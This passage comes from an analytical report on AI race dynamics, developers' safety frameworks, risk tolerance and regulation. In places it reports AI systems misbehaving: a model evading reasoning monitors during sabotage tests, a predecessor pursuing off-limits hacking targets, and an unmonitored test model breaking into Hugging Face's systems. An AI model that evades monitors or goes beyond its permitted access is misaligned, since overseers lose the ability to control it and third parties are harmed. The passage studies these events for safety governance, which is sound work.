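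| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The month lowers the lab's expected value by 0.25 per cent because its profits arrive later, and by another 2.5 per cent because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 per cent. But the lab owns only a third of what a catastrophe would destroy, so it counts only a third of the benefit of waiting. Each month of waiting must therefore cut the danger by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, no lab gains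 or loses ground and the labs together count the whole benefit, so a cut of 0.25 per cent a month is enough.

Of the 8.3 per cent, the contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points, the neglect of other labs' losses for 0.5 and the later profits for 0.25. In the acceptance rule, the contest raises a company's gain from going ahead, and the company neglects other labs' losses because it bears only part of the harm.

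The contest looks less dominant as an explanation of catastrophe risk. In Gan's model, if speed stopped affecting the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if labs first counted all the danger that their own research added, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards would provide only 39 per cent of the improvement. These two shares average 65 per cent. The average drops to 44 per cent when Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 25 per cent instead of 75.

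These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate how real labs behave. Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on research. Gan set the strength of the contest to fit that assumption, so the 7.5 per cent is the part of the assumed speed that the rest of the model does not explain.

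The policy results are more useful than the exact shares. If one lab alone adopted the common rule's pace, its two rivals would slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 per cent. This would achieve about a quarter of the improvement available if all three followed the rule. Making every lab spend 25 per cent of its computing on safety, up from 5 per cent, would still leave a 54 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the labs would put all their remaining computing into research. Gan therefore predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, won't slow the race. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

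### What people do in a race

Few researchers have tested whether people behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and asked each to run a company competing against one rival. Their game builds on an earlier race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which only the player who takes the risk can be harmed by it.

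In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

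A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the participant's group. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race faced none.

The average race should last nine rounds. For a race of that length, the rules imply the following average earnings, shown beside what participants actually did from the second round on:

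| Maximum risk | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56.4% |

At the two higher levels, both players would do much better if they always chose Safe, but each is strongly tempted to get slightly ahead. With a 90 per cent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it, and would earn about 99 units on average.

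Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected participants to play more safely with a 90 per cent maximum than with a 60 per cent maximum, but found no significant difference. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. A board of cautious people might therefore not make a company cautious in a race.

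The researchers added the 10 per cent group after the first results differed from their predictions. In simple comparisons, this group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two. But 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, and the difference in choices was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

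In a further exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the opponent's previous move was the most robust predictor of participants' choices in the main regressions. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

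The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less stable. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was barely significant when the regression included the participant's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.11). After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

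The experiment gives some support to the idea that companies copy each other's risks, and less to the idea that trailing companies are the dangerous ones. Even the evidence for copying is only correlational, because each move depended on all of both players' earlier moves.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that players can behave very differently under the same race rules. The study tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. Humans chose it 56 per cent of the time.

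The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, a much stronger response to risk than people showed. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk level. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, close to the human average, but its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict what the model chose.

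A model's instructions could affect its choices more than the stakes did. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they represented was cautious or fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest increased Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that lets a model make competitive decisions could therefore change how much risk it takes by rewording a prompt.

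The seven models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested a small model outside that group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. If the seven had similar trouble, some of their apparent strategies may have been mistakes.

### From players to companies

Participants in the human experiment spent about 20 minutes on it and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A frontier developer has lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect, and it can talk to its rivals. These differences probably make companies less impulsive, but they don't obviously remove the pressure to keep up. The managers in March and Shapira's research also took more risks when they were below target.

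A more serious weakness is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Without a group that played alone, the results can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the opponent did, so some participants may have chosen it just for the money. A better experiment would vary the size of the prize or remove the opponent, while keeping the danger the same.

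The harm in the game was also private, since participants who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings. They had a selfish reason to take the danger seriously, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Companies whose accidents would mostly hurt other people have less reason to hold back, which suggests that the experiment understates the problem. However, some people who gamble freely with their own money would refuse to gamble with a stranger's life. Shared harm also changes the strategy, because a developer that slows down is still exposed to its rivals' catastrophes, whereas a player in the experiment could avoid all danger by staying Safe.

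### When safety attracts customers

Safety sometimes gives a company an advantage, though most of these models assume it is a disadvantage. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In their model, this makes θ low or even negative, so better performance no longer makes safety harder to achieve.

A small change to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how much customers' preference for safe products could matter. Suppose that preference makes up for a fraction *b* of the speed lost to precautions, so a team's score becomes *c* − (1 − *b*) × *s*. The follower would then have to give up more safety to overtake, and the leader's safety would rise from Δ / *e* to Δ / ((1 − *b*) × *e*). With the earlier lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, the leader's safety would double to 0.8, and the chance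 of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. If *b* were 1, precautions would not lower the team's score, and the race would no longer be a reason to skip them.

The size of *b* in the AI industry is an open question. Jensen and colleagues assume the effect without measuring it. They think a substantial conflict between safety and performance is the more likely case, but they cite one encouraging finding, that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew.

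Whether competition for customers makes a firm more careful probably depends on who would be hurt. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer dosing mistakes because it would have to deal with the consequences. It gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen, and it may switch to a competitor if those refusals interfere with legitimate medical questions. Customers also can't easily judge whether a developer has reduced a rare catastrophic risk, so a reassuring brand may win as much business as real precautions. Competition for customers can therefore make everyday products more reliable while doing little to prevent the disasters that the race models describe.

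## How AI developers write their limits down

Developers make their main promises about catastrophic risks in safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers a company tracks and what it will do about them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and most other companies published theirs after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The companies explain at length how they will look for danger but are much vaguer about how much of it they will accept.

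### From a named danger to a release

Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The developer names a danger, sets a capability threshold, tests its models against it, adds safeguards if a model crosses it, and judges the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step.

OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if there is a plausible route to severe harm and OpenAI can measure the AI ability that would cause it. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas on this basis: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It dropped political persuasion from the list in April 2025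 and now deals with it through its usage rules. The framework also excludes accidents that could kill at most 300 people, although OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms.

Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a High model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat without human help once someone connected it to the right equipment.

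OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and decides in advance which scores would be a warning sign. It can follow the tests with expert probing or laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since people often learn to get more out of a model after its release.

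OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for a model rated Critical. It then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal committee makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

### Where the tolerance enters

OpenAI mostly leaves its risk tolerance implicit in the word "sufficiently". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a company should state the greatest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. Otherwise, its choice of safeguards sets the limit implicitly, and outsiders have trouble scrutinising that limit.

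Suppose a developer promised to keep the chance of its model contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people below 1 in 100,000 a year. It estimates that the chance would be 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, so the safeguards must remove 99 per cent of the risk. If testing suggests that they remove 95 per cent, the remaining risk is 1 in 20,000, which is five times the limit, and the developer can't release the model. A developer that had promised only to minimise the risk sufficiently could release the model with the same test result.

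Nobody knows the starting risk, which gives developers a respectable reason to avoid such numbers. If honest estimates for the unprotected model ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the same safeguards would leave a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 million. The company could then pass or fail its own test depending on which estimate it chose. But a company without a number makes the same choice in private. A published limit at least lets outsiders ask which estimate the company used and notice if it later raises the limit.

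OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 depended on that judgment. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model had reached that level, after Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it released the model two days later.

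OpenAI published substantial evidence about Astra. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI has other filters, the 8.5 per cent that Astra failed to refuse is not the share of attacks that would succeed. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting but off-limits targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI presented these figures without a limit to compare them with, so an outsider can see that Astra did better than Sol, but not whether it passed comfortably or barely.

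OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When told to evade those monitors during certain sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged this acceptable because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in the first place. That may well be right, but the framework doesn't specify how much improvement in behaviour would make up for a model being harder to monitor.

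Even a rule that looks absolute can leave room for judgment. The framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Whether this followed the rule depends on when OpenAI considered this requirement met, and its announcements give no date. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argued that the document wasn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

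### Five frameworks compared

The other large developers build their limits differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly uses critical capability levels, at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic sets capability thresholds but describes most of what should happen once a model reaches them as an argument that a developer should be able to make. xAI has used numerical limits on test results.

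| Developer and version | What the developer looks for | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release at High and also during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas | Plans to reduce the risk, and an explicit decision on whether it is acceptable |
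| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons, AI that could sabotage important work, or automated research | Anthropic's planned protections, and public reasoning on whether benefits justify the remaining risk |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of control | A process for measuring and managing the risk and deciding how to develop and deploy the model |
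| xAI, August 2025 | How often the model answers restricted questions, and how often it lies in a test | Results below fixed limits before release |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but doesn't replace the thresholds. OpenAI judged Astra in September by the existing Critical definition.

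OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in how they treat benefits. OpenAI's written list of factors for its committee to consider includes a model's abilities, the harm they could cause, the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models, but not the model's potential benefits. Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its public risk reports. OpenAI's limit therefore works more like a ceiling, though an undefined one, while Anthropic's can rise with the benefits it expects from its models.

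Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model could help novices make known weapons should have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It stopped specifying exact safeguards for future models because it found such lists too rigid, a sensible choice where methods change every few months. The drawback, which Anthropic admits, is that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. Anthropic expects to meet this industry-wide recommendation for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it, and it has committed to delaying a model only in particular competitive situations.

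Meta has revised its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, and in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) it called the current version "significantly updated and more rigorous". Under the original, Meta would stop developing a model if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help but didn't make the attack possible, Meta would not release it. An outcome-based threshold depends on whether an attack could succeed, so a model doesn't cross it just by scoring well on a biology exam. However, the company can apply such a threshold only to attacks that someone there has already imagined.

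xAI's numbers are the easiest to check. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it set a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 to restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. It also required a model to lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These figures limit how often a safeguard or a model fails, which isn't the same as limiting the chance of harm. If a model answered 1 restricted question in 20 at random, a user who asked 14 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied 49 per cent of the time would meet the honesty limit. Precise numbers can be very permissive, but because xAI published its limits, anyone can see that and object.

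OpenAI and Anthropic also use numbers in their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress, as long as automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. If AI cut a developer's normal time per generation from 20 weeks to 8, this could cross Anthropic's threshold on speed alone, but not OpenAI's, which would require a cut to 4 weeks.

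It is hard to judge a company's risk tolerance from a threshold without also knowing what the company will do after crossing it. Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's, which seems more cautious, but its response is weaker. OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, thorough logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but says it can't on its own guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

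### One model under three frameworks

A hypothetical model gives people with a basic science education moderate help in making a known biological agent. In a trial with harmless substitutes, 10 per cent of novices complete the work using 2021 tools, and 20 per cent complete it using the model. The model doesn't help anyone spread the agent. All the companies have the same results and are acting in good faith.

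OpenAI has to decide whether raising novices from 10 to 20 per cent is "meaningful" assistance. If it is, the model is rated High, and OpenAI must put strong security and misuse protections in place before releasing it. Otherwise, the internal committee may recommend no further action. OpenAI's baseline makes a High rating more likely, because it compares the model with the tools of 2021. Even if a competitor's public model already brought novices up to 19 per cent, OpenAI would count the increase as 10 points rather than 1. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

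Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons *and deploy them*, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Since the imagined model gives no help with spreading the agent, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it falls short. If it decided otherwise, it would apply at least its existing protections, known as ASL-3. These include filters that screen conversations, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft. Anthropic would also discuss the remaining risk and the benefits in a public report, but it publishes these every three to six months, so the report need not come before the release. (A model significantly more capable than earlier ones needs a separate analysis when it comes out.)

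Google DeepMind has a response between doing nothing and applying its full requirements. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April 2026 changes, tracked capability levels trigger a proportionate assessment and protections when a risk is significant but not yet critical. If the imagined model reached a tracked level by giving moderate help, Google DeepMind would have to assess it and apply moderate protections.

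| Framework | If the company judges the help to be below its main threshold | If the company judges the help to be above it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possibly no further action | Strong security and misuse safeguards before release |
| Anthropic | No extra protections required | ASL-3 protections or better, with public reasoning about the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | Proportionate assessment and protections, if the model reaches a tracked level | Plans to reduce the severe risk, and a decision on whether it is acceptable |

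The same trial could thus lead to a delayed release at OpenAI, a partial response at Google DeepMind and no new protections at Anthropic. These outcomes are not a sound basis for ranking the companies' risk tolerance, because the differences come from how each company defined the task, and another example could reverse them. If the model helped with both making and spreading the agent, but only slightly more than 2021 software did, Anthropic and OpenAI might both let it through. Any of the three could also do more than its framework requires. For example, a company that already runs strong filters on all its models would be unlikely to remove them because one model fell just below a threshold.

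xAI's limit would make the size of the help almost irrelevant. If the finished product answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, it would pass, whether the answers raised novices' success by 1 percentage point or 50. That has the advantage of testing the safeguards users actually meet, but it gives a more dangerous model no stricter limit than a less dangerous one.

### How outside graders rate the frameworks

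Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a model of risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking, and they cover finding, analysing and reducing risks and governing the process. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company that disagrees with a grade can see what it was based on.

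Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the industry's best practice on each criterion would still score only 51 per cent.

| Area | Best existing practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
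| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% |

Companies scored low in different areas for different reasons. They could improve their governance quickly by copying one another. For example, most had no senior executive dedicated to risk, and Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a similar position. Risk analysis and evaluation are harder to improve because there is little good practice to copy. This area includes stating a risk tolerance, on which every company scored below 25 per cent. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

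The standard is open to challenge. Siméon Campos helped write both the study and the model of risk management it uses, so the group was partly grading companies on whether they had adopted its own proposal. AI developers also lack the decades of failure data that nuclear engineers and airlines use to estimate probabilities. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also list three limits of their method: companies may not do what they write, the scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and scoring involves judgment. The study predates the 2026 versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so its scores don't apply to them.

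The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, in which Anthropic's C+ was the top grade, has a broader scope. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in an earlier edition. The 2025 editions covered companies' governance, openness and the harm their current products caused, as well as their frameworks. An expert panel turns this evidence into letter grades. Anthropic came first in both exercises, but they partly rely on the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. The two sets of grades can't be converted into one another, and neither measures how likely a company is to cause a disaster.

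### Why a good grade may not mean low risk

A company can have a detailed framework and still fail to apply its safeguards where they matter. In the summer of 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had a published framework that covered cybersecurity and discussed models that act against their developers' wishes. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Readers of the framework could not have known this. OpenAI later said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

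A developer can earn a better grade for disclosure by revealing a risk in its model. OpenAI deserved credit for openness when it admitted that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but the admission was bad news about the model. A rival with the same problem that never tested for it would have had nothing to disclose. It would lose marks for weak testing, but readers might still think its model was safer.

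Risk also depends on what a company builds. Suppose one developer has an excellent framework and a model that, without safeguards, would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Its safeguards reduce that to 1 in 1,000. Another developer has no framework or safeguards, but its model is weaker and the risk is 1 in 10,000. The first company deserves the better grade for its practices, but its remaining risk is ten times higher. DeepSeek has no published framework, so outsiders can't check its limits, but this alone doesn't show how much risk it has accepted.

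The grades are still useful for comparing companies with similar models, because a company that has never defined a threshold is less likely to notice that it has crossed one. They would be better evidence of risk tolerance if companies committed to limits before seeing test results. A developer could publish the worst safeguard performance it would accept, then run the tests and publish the results. If the safeguards performed worse than that and the developer still released the model, outsiders would learn something about its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' current commitments are vague, which makes it hard to predict their decisions or even to tell afterwards whether they kept them.

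### What the law adds

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, including the criteria they use, most of which they choose themselves. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the Code, treats accepting a risk as a separate step from identifying and analysing it.

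OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which are thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, so an accident that killed 300 people would now count. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track.

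OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths determines which harms the company must consider. It sets a minimum for *L* in the acceptance rule but no maximum for *p*, so it doesn't specify the company's risk tolerance. Two companies could use the same definition even if one accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident each year and the other only 1 in a million. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm for most of the risks in the document and won't release a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It describes tiers of capability and promises safety margins, but gives no acceptable probability in its account of how it accepts a risk.

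California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the fine. The law may also discourage precision, because it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" protection than a promise to block 99 per cent of attacks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would legally count as a violation.

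Two other states will add to these duties on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits could close some of the gap between what companies write and what they do, but if a company has promised to reduce a risk "sufficiently", the auditor will still have to ask what it meant.

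## Limits that depend on what competitors do

Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. The risk they will accept then depends partly on the least careful company in the market. If an auditor asks one of these developers what it meant by reducing a risk "sufficiently", the answer may depend on what other companies do.

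### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is what something adds to a baseline. Suppose rivals' models already create a 1.8 per cent chance of a $10 billion disaster, and a company's new model would raise it to 2 per cent. The absolute risk would be 2 per cent and the marginal risk 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that the company expects to gain $100 million from the model and to pay for all the damage if the disaster happens. If it used the absolute risk in the acceptance rule, it would weigh an expected loss of $200 million against that gain and hold the model back. If it used the marginal risk, the expected loss would be $20 million and it would release the model.

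The result of a marginal risk assessment depends heavily on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. A company can compare its model with human performance, with the models of an earlier year, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. That baseline rises whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, whereas OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 stays fixed.

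Other industries seldom reason this way. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so comparison with others keeps standards from falling. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest parallel they offer is a laboratory that may add little risk by working with a virus several others already hold, but those laboratories operate under strict official oversight.

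### Six companies' clauses

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | How competitors mattered in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival's High or Critical system lacked comparable ones |
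| Google DeepMind | It could lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model was critical only if an attack would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It counted the help a model gave beyond existing tools, including models anyone could download |
| Amazon | It counted the help a model gave beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

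Under Meta's rule, if two companies released equally helpful models, neither would be essential to an attack, so both could fall below the critical threshold. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since revised their frameworks. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company said the document containing it was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### OpenAI's conditions

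OpenAI can use its clause only after it has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer's system has reached High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must publicly announce the adjustment. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

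Fortune (2025) reported the change as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Strictly, the clause loosens the safeguards OpenAI requires, but since a High or Critical model can't be released without adequate safeguards, loosening them could have the effect Fortune described.

Confirming what a rival has built is difficult. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, and applied them as a precaution. An outsider has to rely on test results that may not be comparable and may exaggerate what the model can do. Safeguards are even harder to observe, because a company may keep some of them secret. A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates its safeguards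 is more likely to relax its own limits, and under commercial pressure it has little reason to look for either mistake.

OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than the rival limits how far its standards can fall, but it sets no minimum gap. If the rival's filters stopped 50 per cent of attacks, OpenAI could meet this condition with filters that stopped 51 per cent, although it would still have to meet the other conditions.

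OpenAI's internal committee also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival released a dangerous model, the committee could therefore judge OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient without any formal adjustment, and so without the public notice that the clause requires.

### When a rival's model is a true substitute

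The marginal argument can be sound. Suppose 100 people want to build a weapon, and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding with an unprotected model and no chance otherwise. Suppose also that a rival has already released such a model, and that all 100 know about it and can easily use it. The expected number of successes is 1. A second company can drop its own safeguards, and save what they cost, without raising that number, because everyone who could misuse its model already has the rival's.

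If 30 of the 100 have never heard of the rival's model or can't get it to run, the expected number of successes is 0.7, and it rises to 1 when the second, better-known company relaxes its limits. If the other 70 could also raise their chance to 1.5 per cent each by using the two models together, the figure would reach 1.35, almost double the original 0.7. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is most dangerous or can switch to it freely, and they think a second model would probably give attackers some extra help.

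Substitution matters much less for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives bad medical advice, a company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to harm, even if a rival's users already face the same risk. A system that might escape human control also adds to the risk from other such systems. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent, and the danger could be greater if they interacted.

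The courts may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the worker's disease. Each mine could claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions a court would hold all of them liable. A company that had recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In the acceptance rule, relaxing a limit might lower the company's estimate of *p* while raising *s*.

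### Five small shares

Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 5 per cent (4.9 per cent if the chances are independent). Each can truthfully say that its own share is small and that about four fifths of the danger would remain if it withdrew. A regulator that approves any company adding one point or less would approve all five. To keep the total risk to 2 per cent, it would have to consider the companies together and refuse the third.

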